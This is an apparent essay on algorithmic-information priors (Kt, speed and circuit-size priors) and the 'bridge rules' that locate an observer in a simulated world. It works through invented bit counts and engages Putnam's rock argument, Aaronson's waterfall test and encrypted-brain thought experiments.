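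Hal Finney (1999), in *Information content of the brain*, had applied the same reasoning to a person. He estimated that a record of every state of a brain over a 70-year life would take no more than about 10^39 bits. A counting program of about 100 bits eventually prints this record, but stating where it is takes another 10^39 bits. For a brain in a simulated quantum universe, he suggested searching with a template of a generic brain instead of giving a location. He thought the search program would be easy to write and that most of its length would be the template, which he put at between 10^13 and 2 × 10^27 bits.

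Even with a short template, the counting program has a high Kt. Counting up to a number with 10^39 binary digits takes at least 2^(10^39 − 1) steps, which adds about 10^39 bits to Kt. Hutter deliberately leaves out computation time when judging a theory of everything. He points out that quantum electrodynamics is a nightmare to compute with but is still the theory of all chemical processes. Using Kt lowers the prior weight of a world that takes longer to compute, without implying that the theory describing it is wrong.

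### Printing the experience outright

The simplest alternative to all these programs contains the experience itself and copies it to the output, without simulating a world. If the experience has n bits and no useful shorter description, the program is about n bits long and takes about n steps, so its Kt score is n + log n, ignoring the few bits for the copy instruction.

In the standing example, the search bridge's total is 1,499 bits, so printing has a lower total when n is below about 1,490. Under M the threshold is about 1,100, because M doesn't count the world's running time. Under S_Fast it is about 1,290, because the printing program's length is also counted twice. If the address bridge needs only 2^150 steps of the world, its total under Kt is 1,450 bits, and printing has a lower total only when n is below about 1,440.

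A text of 1,490 bits is less than 200 characters long, at eight bits per character. A program that prints an incompressible megabyte scores nearly eight million bits worse than the search bridge. The world would have to take roughly 2^8,000,000 steps for the two to score equally. A time charge therefore makes it more plausible that a very brief or sparse experience has no world behind it, but makes almost no difference for a rich one.

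Some programs simulate less than a whole world but do more than print stored data. Finney considered one that simulates a single brain and feeds it a recording of its lifetime sensory input. He estimated this input at 5 × 10^8 bits per second, or about 10^18 bits over 70 years. Simulating one brain is much faster than simulating a universe, but under Kt the extra speed saves at most 399 bits, which is negligible next to the length of the recording.

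### Moments of time as addresses

An observer has a place in time as well as in space, so a program that locates one may have to specify when to stop simulating the world. Bennett (2016), in *Boltzmann's Brain and Wigner's Friend*, shows that this can take many bits, using the example of a cellular automaton, a row of cells that change together according to a fixed rule. While the world is young, a short program can reproduce its current state by rerunning its history from a simple beginning. Long after the world has settled into equilibrium, the program must also specify how many steps to run. If the state has n bits, this number typically takes about n bits to write. A program that reruns the true history is then no more plausible than one that prints the state outright.

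A charge for time breaks this tie in favor of printing. A number that takes n bits to write is around 2^n, so running the world for that many steps adds another n bits under Kt. The true history then has a Kt of about 2n bits, while printing takes n + log n. For a state of 1,000 bits, the totals are about 2,000 and 1,010 bits.

Another problem arises if the world never ends. Tamsin Leake, who researches the theory of agents at Orthogonal, describes an endlessly growing pattern in Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton, that contains infinitely many copies of the same person. A prior over programs assigns a weight to the whole pattern but doesn't determine how to divide that weight among the copies. If we label the copies by the time step t at which they appear, we need a weight for each t, and the weights must have a finite sum.

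Weighting step t by 1/t, which looks natural to anyone used to speed priors, gives an infinite total that no constant can scale down to one. The steps from 2^k to 2^(k+1) together get about 0.69, however large k is, and there are infinitely many such stretches. If the world ended after 2^399 steps, the total would be about 277 and we could divide by that, but the probability of living in the first million steps would then depend on when the world ended. S_Kt also divides by running time, but its total is finite because it multiplies by 2^(−length) as well, and those factors add up to at most one over all programs.

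With a weight of 1/t², each stretch gets about half as much as the one before, and the total is π²/6, or about 1.64. A weight of 2^(−K(t)), which depends on how easy t is to describe, also has a finite total, at most 1. The table gives the penalty in bits for two moments, using the standard bound of log t + 2 log log t for describing an ordinary number and ignoring constants.

| Weight of step t | Total over all t | Cost of an ordinary step near 2^100 | Cost of step 2^100 exactly |
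|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t | infinite | 100 | 100 |
| 1/t² | about 1.64 | 200 | 200 |
| 2^(−K(t)) | at most 1 | about 113 | about 12 |
| 2^(−K(t))/t | at most 1 | about 213 | about 112 |

The last row applies to S_Kt when a program states t and runs the world for t steps.

Leake argued for the second of these weights in the comments on *Is quantum phenomena anthropic evidence for BQP=BPP?*, a post about whether slow-to-compute quantum worlds should contain observers like us. The post proposes a prior that penalizes late steps, probably quadratically, on the grounds that anthropic probabilities break down without one. A commenter replied that Solomonoff's method already gives well-behaved probabilities because its programs are prefix-free. Leake answered that this settles the weights of programs but not the weights of places within a program. When the commenter suggested applying the universal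 prior again, to the numbers of the places, Leake called one over the square of the number "a lot simpler than invoking the universal prior twice".

The commenter gave several reasons for preferring the universal prior. It uses one measure of complexity for everything, and it agrees with the weight that Solomonoff's method gives to a world and a location together. It also dominates the inverse square, so at every t its weight is at least some fixed fraction of 1/t². The reverse is false. For example, specifying step 2^100 takes only about 12 bits under the universal prior but 200 under the inverse square, and the gap is far wider for step 2^1,000.

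The argument from agreement is the strongest if the bridge is part of the program. A bridge that stops the world at step t has to encode t, so its length already includes about K(t) bits and there is no need to apply the universal prior again. Dominance matters for prediction because it limits how much worse the universal prior can do than the inverse square. Leake's choice has a practical advantage because 1/t² is easy to calculate, whereas no procedure computes K(t) for every t.

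For ordinary moments, S_Kt nearly matches the penalty Leake wants, with no special rule for time. Stating t takes a little over log t bits and running to it adds another log t, for a total slightly above the 2 log t bits of an inverse square. The two differ most at moments that are easy to describe. Under S_Kt, an observer at exactly step 2^100 has about 2^101 times the weight of one at an ordinary step nearby, while the inverse square gives them almost the same weight.

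## Charging by circuit size

Kt and the speed priors count the steps of a machine that runs a program. Another way to measure a computation is to count the gates in a Boolean circuit that performs it without a program. Each gate computes a new bit from one or two others. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. Wires carry bits from the circuit's inputs to gates and from gates to later gates, never in a loop, so each gate acts once. The circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. Sergeev (2026), in *Complexity of basic boolean operators for digital circuit design*, compares size with the area of a chip and depth with the time a signal takes to cross it.

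We can represent an experience of 2^50 bits with a circuit that has 50 inputs. The inputs give a position in the experience, and the output is the bit at that position. Without a convention like this, a circuit could output constant bits with no gates, and every experience would have a circuit size of zero. At Finney's rate of 5 × 10^8 bits per second, 2^50 bits is about 26 days of sensory input.

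### From steps to gates

The direct way to turn a machine's run into a circuit gives every cell of the tape its own gates at every step. A run of t steps on t cells then takes about t² gates, most of which only copy a cell that hasn't changed. Nicholas Pippenger and Michael Fischer reduced this to around t log t in 1979. *Improved Bounds on the Space Complexity of Circuit Evaluation* (Shalunov, 2025) reproduces Michal Koucký's shorter proof of this bound.

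Koucký's circuit divides a tape of t cells into nine blocks. It finds the block that contains the machine's head and moves that block and its two neighbors to the front. A smaller circuit of the same design then simulates the machine on those three blocks for t/9 steps, during which the head can't leave them, and the blocks go back to their places. Three such rounds simulate t/3 steps. Moving the blocks takes a number of gates proportional to t, so

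size(t) = 3 × size(t/3) + constant × t

Each level of this recursion adds the same constant multiple of t, and the number of levels grows as log t, so the total grows as t log t.

The world in the standing example runs for 2^399 steps, which becomes a circuit of about 2^408 gates, ignoring a constant factor. The circuit is regular enough for a short program to print, so describing it takes only a constant number of bits beyond the 1,000-bit world program. Conversely, Pippenger showed that a machine can evaluate a circuit of s gates in about s × log² s steps. Running time and circuit size are therefore close, and the important choice is how to turn size into a penalty.

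### KT complexity

Allender, Buhrman and colleagues (2005), in *Power from Random Strings*, defined a relative of Kt that tracks circuit size:

KT(x) = min ( |d| + t )

Here d is a description from which a universal machine can work out any chosen bit of x within t steps. KT adds the running time itself, whereas Kt adds its logarithm. In KT, t is also the time for one bit rather than the whole string, so it can be far smaller than the length of x. Suppose the earlier program A, which is 20 bits long, takes 2^30 steps to produce each bit of x, and program B, which is 30 bits long, takes 2^10. A's total under KT is then more than a billion and B's is 1,054, although their totals under Kt differ by only ten.

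The size of the smallest circuit for x is at most about the fourth power of KT(x), and KT(x) is at most about the square of that size, ignoring logarithms and constants. Allender and van Melkebeek later corrected the definition of size behind this result in *A Comment Regarding KT and Circuit Size*. If only the connections count, a string of n zeros has a circuit of constant size, but its KT is at least about log n for infinitely many n, because the description must determine where the string ends. The result holds if size includes the inputs as well as the connections.

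Allender and colleagues also connect KT to earlier measures. KT becomes Kt, up to a constant factor, if the machine can get the result of a suitable exponentially long computation in one step. It becomes Kolmogorov complexity, up to a constant factor and a logarithmic term, if the machine can determine in one step whether any given program halts. Kt is thus roughly the size of a circuit in which one gate can perform an exponentially long computation. This relation is too loose to carry over to priors, since doubling a complexity of 1,499 bits squares the weight.

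### One bit per gate, or the logarithm

The harsher way to penalize size is to give a circuit a weight of 2^(−size), so that each gate adds one bit to the penalty. Even without the logarithmic factor, counting one gate for each of Lloyd's 10^120 operations gives the world a penalty of 10^120 bits.

A circuit can also store the experience as a lookup table. Frandsen and Miltersen (2005), in *Reviewing Bounds on the Circuit Size of the Hardest Functions*, show that the hardest function of n inputs needs about 2^n/n gates. Any experience of 2^50 bits therefore has a circuit of about 2^50/50, or 2 × 10^13, gates, even if it has no pattern. That is negligible next to the number of gates needed to simulate the world, so almost all the weight goes to circuits that simulate no world and need no bridge rule.

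No experience that fits inside the universe is long enough for simulating the universe to take fewer gates than storing the experience in a table. The table would need 10^120 gates only if the experience had about 4 × 10^122 bits, and by Lloyd's estimate all the matter in the observable universe can register only about 10^90. Real experiences have patterns, so their smallest circuits are probably smaller than a full table. Such a circuit might compute the parts of a view that stay the same from one moment to the next, but it would compute only what takes fewer gates to compute than to store.

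KT leads to the same outcome. Storing x gives a KT value of its length plus a logarithmic term, or about eight million for an incompressible megabyte, while simulating the world to compute even one bit of x gives a value of about 2^399.

The milder penalty divides by circuit size. Weights of 1/size have an infinite total, like the weights of 1/t for moments, so we again multiply by 2^(−length), where length is the length of a program that prints the circuit. The penalty in bits is then length plus log size. For the world, this is 1,000 + 408 = 1,408 bits, compared with 1,399 under Kt. Converting steps to gates adds about nine bits in this example, and converting back adds about 17, apart from constants. This measure behaves much like S_Kt, and under joint charging the search bridge keeps its 200-bit lead over the address bridge.

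### Why a gate should cost more than one bit

Evan Hubinger, who studies which priors would suit training AI systems, considers circuit size in the forum post *Musings on the Speed Prior*. He argues that a penalty on running time gives a proper probability distribution only when combined with a separate penalty on length, but that a penalty on circuit size is enough by itself because the number of gates is already a kind of description length.

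The argument works if size is the number of bits needed to describe the circuit, but at one bit per gate the penalty is too small. Frandsen and Miltersen describe a circuit with n inputs and s gates in at most (s + 1) × (7 + log(n + s)) bits. Most of those bits specify where each gate gets its inputs. In the table of 2 × 10^13 gates, each gate takes about 51 bits to describe, so the whole table still takes about 2^50 bits. The table can have fewer gates than entries only because its wiring also encodes information.

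Counting one bit per gate leaves this information out, and the weights of all circuits then have no finite total. The total is finite if only functions of 50 inputs are considered, but the resulting prior can hardly learn. Suppose that the first half of the 2^50 output bits has followed a simple rule. The other 2^49 bits can continue in 2^(2^49) ways, and a table for any of them needs only about 2^49/49 gates. Together, the continuations that break the rule outweigh the one that follows it by a factor of roughly 2^(0.98 × 2^49). On average, this amounts to giving each further bit about a 51 per cent chance of following the rule.

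Including the wiring in the penalty removes this problem, because a table for 2^49 patternless bits then takes about 2^49 bits. But the world still has a far larger penalty than the table, because a list of its gates and their connections would take more than 10^122 bits, while the table takes only 2^50. The world's penalty is smaller only if we count the length of the shortest program that prints the list, instead of the list itself. That program has about 1,000 bits, and M already counts only program length.

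### The price of a location in gates

If we penalize each gate, a world can still be worth considering as long as we take its history as given and count only the gates in the bridge. The bridge is then a circuit whose inputs are the bits of the history. For simplicity, assume that each of the N = 2^300 candidates is a single bit and that the information needed to test it is available nearby.

A circuit can read a fixed address through a wire from the right bit to the output, which uses no gates. Counting one bit per gate therefore adds no penalty for any location in the world. Carlsmith's million people called Joe would all have the same weight, but equal weights can sum to one only if the number of rooms is finite.

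If the address is an input to the circuit, so that one bridge can serve every observer, the circuit needs a selector, or multiplexer. The best known design arranges the N bits in a square grid and decodes half of the address into a signal for one column and the other half into a signal for one row. One gate per bit checks the column, about one more per bit combines the results within each row, and relatively few gates pick the row. The total is about 2N gates, and Sergeev reports a proven minimum of 2N − 2. *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (2026) gives a slightly higher minimum, 2N + log N − 2, for circuits with only AND, OR and NOT gates. Fixing the address makes every gate in the selector redundant and leaves only the wire.

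On the random-access machine of the previous section, fetching a bit from a 300-bit address took 2^9 steps. The selector needs about 2^301 gates to do the same, because a circuit must have a path from every place it might read. Reading several places together takes fewer gates than using a separate selector for each. Sergeev describes a circuit that reads two addresses with about 3N gates instead of 4N, where N is the number of places it might read, and cites a result that the number of gates stays proportional to N for up to N/log³ N addresses. Reading an experience scattered over many places therefore need not take many more gates than reading a single bit.

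An exhaustive search needs a copy of the test for every candidate. A test of 2^20 steps unrolls into about 2^24 gates, so 2^300 copies have about 2^324. For N candidates, finding the first that passes and sending its bit to the output takes about 4N more gates, a negligible addition. The search may not need a full copy per candidate, since W. J. Paul found functions that can be computed on two separate inputs with fewer than twice the gates needed for one. The possible saving is limited, because a gate merges at most two signals into one, so a circuit whose output can depend on any of N bits has at least N − 1 gates.

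This minimum also removes most of the benefit of a clever search. The earlier search, which halved the candidates with each test, took only about 2^28 steps. A circuit must include both halves because the test could select either one. Choosing between two halves takes three gates for each bit that remains, and all the choices together take about 3N gates.

With lengths of 300 bits for an address and 100 for a search, the costs of the bridges alone are:

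| Bridge | Gates | Cost at one bit per gate | Length + log gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed address | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Address as input | about 2^301 | 2^301 | 601 |
| Search by halving | about 2^302 | 2^302 | 402 |
| Exhaustive search | about 2^324 | 2^324 | 424 |

The last column counts the single wire as one gate, whose logarithm is zero. The fixed address has the lowest total in both columns, as the address did under separate charging in Kt. Joint charging helps the search only when the penalty is logarithmic. The search's 2^324 gates then add almost nothing to the logarithm of the world's 2^408, and the search comes out ahead by 200 bits. At one bit per gate, the search adds 2^324 bits however large the world is.

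### Charging for wires

The forum post *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* defines the circuit-size prior by the number of "gates/wires", without distinguishing the two. The choice makes little difference to a circuit's total size, because each gate has at most two incoming wires. But a fixed address consists entirely of wire, so its penalty depends on how much each wire adds. If a wire's penalty is the number of bits needed to describe it, naming one of 2^300 starting points adds 300 bits, the same as under M.

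A prior could also penalize circuits by their wire length. Legenstein and Maass (2005) proposed this measure in *Wire length as a circuit complexity measure* for circuits like those in the brain, where connections take up much of the room. They place gates, inputs and outputs on the points of a flat grid, let wires cross freely, and use the smallest total wire length of any arrangement. For a function of n inputs whose smallest circuit has C gates, the wire length is at least C + n − 1, and at most about C²/2 plus the larger of n² and nC. It can therefore range from proportional to the number of gates to proportional to the square of that number.

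A square grid of 2^300 candidates is 2^150 units wide, so a wire from a typical candidate to the edge is about 2^150 units long. Observers near the edge would have an enormous advantage. But if the layout leaves a free point beside every candidate, the output can sit next to the observer, and every address needs only one unit of wire. Someone has to decide where the output may go, and that decision affects the observers' weights as much as the charge does.

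A good position does not help a selector, because it needs wires to all the candidates. A branching layout described by Legenstein and Maass can keep its wire length proportional to N. Each of the search's tests has about 2^24 gates, so the wires in all the tests together have a length between about 2^324 and 2^348.

### Depth and realizable speed

In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger argues that a strong enough bias toward speed always leads to a lookup table that memorizes everything, whether speed is measured by a Turing machine's running time or by circuit depth. A commenter agreed about Turing machines but not about depth. A table with n entries has depth of about log n, because the circuit has to use the whole position to find the right entry. A function that returns the last binary digit of its input needs only constant depth, so a penalty on depth favors that function over the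 table. Hubinger replied that he was assuming the intended function would be deeper than log n, which he considered a mild assumption for any realistic task.

The commenter is right that the collapse is incomplete, but the exception is too narrow to cover a simulated world. A table for 2^50 bits has depth less than 60. Even if every part of the world runs in parallel, the chain of events from its beginning to an observer is far longer than that.

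For a bridge in a given world, however, charging by depth gives the opposite result from charging by size. The copies of the test run in parallel, so searching 2^300 candidates takes little longer than testing one. Picking out the first success and its bit adds about 900 levels to a test that may have about a million. If the penalty is length plus log depth, it is about 120 bits for the exhaustive search and 300 for the fixed address.

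This advantage depends on wires that carry signals instantly over any distance and take up no room. To correct this, the commenter proposed "realizable-speed" priors, which give the most probability to the algorithm that produces the answer fastest under a chosen model of physics. The model could even be Conway's Game of Life. In the commenter's example, circuits are three-dimensional, each gate takes one unit of space and time, each wire takes space and time in proportion to its length, and gates and wires can't overlap.

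A big table is slow in this model because signals have to cross it. A cube with room for 2^50 entries is about 100,000 units wide, so a table that took fewer than 60 levels now takes on the order of 100,000 units of time. The commenter adds that heat may limit the number of gates within a given distance to the square of that distance instead of the cube, in which case the table takes about 2^25, or 34 million, units of time. Many more rules are then faster than the table. The world is still slower if its answer depends on all 2^408 gates, because they fill a cube 2^136 units wide.

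Hubinger thought the proposal was basically a prior on circuit size. The commenter replied that a size prior ignores the congestion of wires, and would choose a circuit with one gate fewer even if it were ten times as deep. The two priors also treat bridges differently. The search's 2^324 gates fill a cube 2^108 units wide, so it takes around 2^108 units of time. The fixed address uses a wire from a typical place among 2^300 candidates, which takes about 2^100. The commenter's proposal counts only speed, so it favors the fixed address. If we also count length and take the logarithm of time, the search totals 100 + 108 = 208 bits and the address 300 + 100 = 400. Even if the output were right next to the observer, the address would total 300 bits, 92 more than the search.

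## Bridge rules that do the computing themselves

The address and search bridges both read an experience that the world has already produced. But a bridge rule is a program, and its definition also allows it to compute the experience itself without using the world. Philosophers of mind have debated a version of this problem for decades, usually using a rock as the example instead of the world.

### Rocks, walls and waterfalls

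In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system runs every finite automaton, a machine that moves among a fixed list of states according to fixed rules. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) reconstructs the argument. Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. Radiation from outside keeps changing the rock, so its exact physical state never repeats. Let s1 stand for all the states the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 for those in the second, and so on up to s7. Define A as "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and B as "s2, s4 or s6". Under these definitions the rock goes through the automaton's sequence, ABABABA. The same method works for any other sequence, including the one a computer would go through while simulating a brain. John Searle similarly argued that under the right interpretation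 his wall was running the word processor WordStar.

Putnam and Searle were attacking computationalism, the view that the mind is a kind of computer program. If running the right program is enough for a mind, and a rock runs every program, then the rock has every mind. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) restates a version of the argument called "Dancing with Pixies", in which rocks, clouds and rivers would all be conscious.

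The computer scientist Scott Aaronson illustrates the trick with a waterfall whose physics takes each starting state to a different final state. Suppose each starting state stands for a chess position, and each final state is labeled with a good move in the corresponding position. The waterfall now "computes" chess moves, but whoever wrote the labels had to find those moves first.

Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, sketch a proof that we can read many physical systems as performing infinitely many computations. Their proof uses systems that can run any program, where fixing the part of the starting state that encodes the program determines which computation the system performs. Such a system does the computing itself, unlike the waterfall, where the person who writes the labels does it.

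### Chalmers's reply

Most defenders of computationalism have responded by restricting the mapping from physical to computational states, as Schweizer notes in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*. Chalmers requires the mapping to hold for what would have happened as well as what did happen. An automaton in state A must go to B however it reached A, and its rules also cover states it never enters on a particular run. Putnam's definitions cover only what the rock did in those seven minutes.

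Chalmers then shows that this requirement is easy to meet. A rock with a reliable clock and a dial that stays where it is put meets it for every automaton without inputs. Inputs make the task harder, but a system that records every input it receives can still meet it. For example, one machine might always output zero, while another tests whether each input is prime and then outputs zero regardless of the result. If we give the first machine a dial and a record of its inputs, it implements the second, because the mapping computes the prime tester's state from the record.

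Chalmers's remedy is to describe a mind as an automaton with many separate parts, each of which must correspond to its own region of the physical system. A system could meet this condition without really performing the computation only if every part recorded the previous state of all the parts. A system with just three parts would then triple in size at each step, making it about 5 × 10^47 times larger after 100 steps. Chalmers concludes that no realistic system could do this, but still thinks a better definition should exclude such cases in principle.

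Neither M nor Kt contains anything like Chalmers's requirement. A program only has to print the experience that occurred, and what it would have printed in other circumstances does not affect its weight. Some philosophers think the requirement is wrong for consciousness too. Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* replies to Chalmers that, over a finite stretch of time, any open system can reproduce the states of a program's actual run. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes the remaining puzzle, which is that what a system computes depends on what it would have done, while what somebody feels now seems to depend only on what is happening. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) sides with Chalmers, arguing that a rock never has a mind's pattern of responses, however we label its states.

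The requirement may also be too weak. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a theorem by Sutter and colleagues about artificial neural networks. Under mild conditions, and if the mapping can be chosen freely, any network that performs a task implements every algorithm for that task, even when we test the mapping by intervening on the network's internal states. Such mappings exist under these conditions, but Sutter and colleagues had great difficulty finding them in experiments.

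### Aaronson's test

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, asks how somebody would use the waterfall to play chess. The argument has three premises:

1. If the waterfall computes chess moves, we can encode a position as a starting state and decode a good move from the final state.
2. The waterfall deserves credit for the move only if the encoding and decoding are too weak to find it by themselves.
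3. Any program that finds moves with the waterfall's help could be replaced by one that does equally well without it, in similar time and memory.

It follows that the waterfall contributes nothing to the chess, whoever is looking at it.

The first premise ties computation to use. That works for chess, where somebody wants the answer, but less well for minds, because a person can have experiences that nobody else ever decodes.

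The limit on encoding and decoding has a precedent in complexity theory. To identify the hardest problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length), computer scientists usually show that every other problem in the class can be translated into the hard one. But if the translation may itself take polynomial time, it can solve the original problem directly, so every problem counts as hardest. Computer scientists therefore allow the translation only a tiny working memory. Cotler and Rezchikov (2024), in *Computational Dynamical Systems*, need a similar limit to define when a continuous physical system simulates a computer. They show that the definition becomes trivial if the encoders and decoders are unlimited.

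The limit on the decoder is hard to set for brains. If a computer can simulate a brain in polynomial time, a decoder limited to polynomial time can do the same without using the waterfall's states. The limit has to be tighter than the computation needed to simulate the brain, so no single class of "efficient" mappings works for every mind.

The claim that the waterfall is dispensable is a conjecture, and Aaronson says that settling it would require knowing the physics of waterfalls in detail. The claim also assumes a reasonable encoding of the waterfall's states, since an encoding could have the chess moves built into it. Aaronson replies that every computational problem depends on such an assumption. Factoring, for instance, is trivial if each number is given as a product of primes. Hiding the answer in the encoding is harder with bridge rules, because the world program determines how the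 history is encoded, and any re-encoding by the bridge adds to the bridge's length and running time.

### The same test in bits

Complexity classes describe how the work grows over an infinite family of problems, but an experience is one finite string. Kt can measure the work for a single string. Nobody seems to have applied Aaronson's test to bridge rules in this way, but a version follows from the definitions. For a given history, the test adds the bridge's length to the logarithm of its own running time and compares the sum with Kt(x), the smallest such sum for any program that produces the experience x with no input. The history contributes to the experience only if the bridge's sum is smaller.

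Suppose a simple creature lives at a 300-bit address in the standing example's world. Suppose also that the cheapest way to compute its whole experience from nothing is a 250-bit program that takes 2^100 steps. We can attach that program to the world as a bridge that ignores its input. The totals in bits are:

| Program | M | Kt, joint charging | Kt, separate charging |
|---|---|---|---|
| World with address bridge | 1,300 | 1,699 | 1,708 |
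| World with self-computing bridge | 1,250 | 1,649 | 1,749 |
| Self-computing program alone | 250 | 350 | 350 |

Under M, the self-computing bridge beats the address because it is 50 bits shorter. It still wins under joint charging, which counts the running time of world and bridge together, because the bridge's 2^100 steps add almost nothing to the world's 2^399. But the same program without the world beats both by more than a thousand bits. Nearly all the weight of this experience therefore comes from a program that contains no world, even though the creature does live in one.

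Separate charging adds 100 bits for the bridge's own work, and the address now wins by 41. This is also the history's contribution, since reading the experience costs 309 bits and computing it costs 350. (S_Fast, which counts length twice, reverses the order again, with 2,999 bits for the self-computing bridge and 3,008 for the address.)

A self-computing bridge for a human observer is far shorter if it contains our world program instead of a lifetime of sensory input. Suppose the official world is a rock, with a 50-bit program that runs for 2^40 steps. The bridge does not use the rock. It runs our 1,000-bit world program and then applies the 100-bit search. The total is 1,150 bits under M and 1,549 under joint charging. Without the rock, the totals are 1,100 and 1,499, so the rock adds only 50 useless bits. This agrees with Aaronson's conclusion about the waterfall.

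Under separate charging, the rock with its enormous bridge totals 50 + 40 + 1,100 + 399 = 1,589 bits, while our own world totals 1,708 with the address bridge and 1,819 with the search. You would therefore be easier to find in the rock than in the world you live in. This happens because the rock's bridge simulates our world itself, so one logarithm covers both the simulation and the search. Separate charging is safe only if the world is fixed in advance. If world and bridge can vary together, putting everything into the bridge gives the lowest total.

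A penalty on the length of the mapping alone would not reliably exclude the rock. Millhouse, in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, proposes ranking rival interpretations of a system by their Kolmogorov complexity, provided they also get the counterfactuals right. A mapping from a clock's reading t to the state of some mind program after t steps is only a little longer than the program itself, but applying it requires running the program. A mapping from real neurons to thoughts might be longer but much faster to apply.

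The forum post *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* raises a different worry about length. A bridge that recognises computations might have to describe every layer between the physics and the mind, including logic gates, machine code and programming languages. A simple theory of implementation would avoid this, but the post suggests that the right definition, even if simple, may be impossible to compute. A limit on length plus log time would remove that obstacle to searching for a mapping, just as it makes Kt computable, but the search might not find the right one.

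### A brain stored in encrypted form

Some slow bridges seem to extract something that is really there. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it, producing an encrypted answer. In his talk *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, Aaronson asked whether a brain simulation run under homomorphic encryption would be conscious if the key were lost.

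Jessica Taylor argues in *homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* that an encrypted simulation of a brain would probably still be conscious. If an ordinary simulated brain is conscious, encrypting it with the key close by changes little, since anyone can decrypt the results. Moving the key a centimetre further away should not end the experience, and neither should repeating the move until the key is a light year away. It would then be odd if destroying the key switched off the distant mind at once. But without the key, nobody could work out the mind's contents from the present physical state in any reasonable time. Taylor concludes that either mental facts are too hard to compute even from a complete description of reality, or reality has more computing power or more information than physics does.

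*Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated* (2020) starts from a simplified form of the same encryption and reaches the opposite conclusion, that no algorithm can generate the experiences of a particular human. Anyone who accepts that conclusion would reject Taylor's assumption about ordinary simulations.

Under Kt, the encrypted brain is expensive to read, but not impossible. Suppose the computer has a 300-bit address, the key has 256 bits, and trying one key takes 2^40 steps. Suppose also that recognising a successful decryption takes 100 bits of instructions. A bridge can contain the key or try all 2^256 keys:

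| Bridge | Kt, joint charging | Kt, separate charging |
|---|---|---|
| Address of an unencrypted brain | 1,699 | 1,708 |
| Address and key | 1,955 | 1,995 |
| Address and trying every key | 1,799 | 2,095 |

Encryption adds 287 bits with separate charging but only 100 with joint charging. The guessing attack takes 2^296 steps, more than any physical computer could finish, but joint charging adds them to the 2^399 steps needed to simulate the world, so they barely change the total.

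A bridge that can read the world's whole history may not need to guess the key. Taylor notes that the past could still reveal a key that somebody has since erased, and the bridge can copy it from there. Destroying the key then makes no difference, but moving it farther from the computer does, because the bridge needs directions from one to the other. In three dimensions, each doubling of the distance adds about three bits to those directions, so moving the key from a centimetre away to a light year away adds about 180 bits. Taylor considers it implausible for consciousness to fade with distance in this way. But an observer's weight can fade without any change in what the observer feels, just as it does for people in rooms with longer numbers.

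One commenter on Taylor's post saw no reason why someone who knows the physical state of a brain should be able to compute its contents efficiently. Kt doesn't imply that they should be able to. A slow bridge lowers the probability of being the encrypted person, but that person may still exist and have experiences.

### A difference of degree

Whether a rock has a mind seems to have a yes or no answer, but running time is a matter of degree. Aaronson faces the same difficulty with an imaginary lookup table that holds a reply to every possible conversation. Some philosophers would deny that the table is conscious but accept that an efficient program with identical replies is. The difference between exponential and polynomial size would then separate things with minds from things without them, and Aaronson is reluctant to take a position on whether it does. Chalmers also relies on size in his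 reply when he dismisses fakes that would be larger than the universe.

Some recent work has stopped trying to use the definition of implementation to limit which computations a system implements. Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, allows that everything may implement every computation, but argues that once the context fixes a way of describing a system, the claim that it implements a particular computation is substantial. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* also accepts the liberal definition, but focuses on which mappings explain anything. A good mapping should predict what the system will do in new situations, and the paper suggests that a mapping foreign to how the system works is unlikely to do so. This gives a reason to prefer some mappings that doesn't depend on running time, although it presupposes a system whose future behaviour we want to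 predict.

Somebody who wants only a prior over experiences doesn't need a boundary. Under joint charging, the program with the rock still counts towards your experience, but its weight is 2^(−50) times that of the same program without the rock.

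## Whether a time charge favours large-scale, easily read bridges

What a person experiences seems to depend on fairly large things, such as which nerves in the brain fire. The same information also exists in much smaller things, including the positions of ions in a nerve and, a moment later, the motions of air molecules that the warmth of the head has disturbed. A bridge rule could read the experience from any of them. M counts only the length of the instructions, so if a short program could reconstruct a thought from the air, it would have as much weight as an equally short one that looks at the nerves. A charge for running time seems to correct this:

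1. Large-scale variables, such as the position of a pointer on a dial or the firing of a nerve, are quick to read.
2. Recovering the same information from microscopic details takes a long computation.
3. The prior charges for running time.
4. Bridges that read large-scale variables therefore gain weight over bridges that read microscopic ones.

Nobody seems to have published the argument in this form. Physicists have studied how objects leave records in their surroundings, but the bit counts here come from the definitions of the priors and the invented figures in the standing example.

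### Averaging 10^23 particles

The first premise is false if the world program simulates every particle. The history then lists the position of each atom at each moment, but not the position of the pointer, which is the average of the positions of its roughly 10^23 atoms. Adding up 10^23 numbers takes about 2^76 steps, while looking up one atom takes only a few. People find pointers easier to read than atoms because their eyes and hands are large too, but a bridge reads the history directly.

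Here are the totals in bits when a bridge with a 300-bit address takes one reading in the standing example's world:

| What the bridge reads | Steps | Kt, joint charging | Kt, separate charging |
|---|---|---|---|
| One atom of the pointer | 2^9 | 1,699 | 1,708 |
| A sample of a million atoms | 2^20 | 1,699 | 1,719 |
| The average of all 10^23 atoms | 2^76 | 1,699 | 1,775 |

Separate charging favours the single atom over the full average by 67 bits. The gap is less than 76 bits because even the quickest bridge spends 2^9 steps on the address. It does so only once, so the gap approaches 76 bits as the number of readings grows. Joint charging makes effectively no difference between them. Even if an experience contained a megabyte of readings and each needed its own average, the bridge would take 2^99 steps, which is negligible beside the world's 2^399. So a time charge either favours the microscopic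 bridge or has no meaningful effect on the choice.

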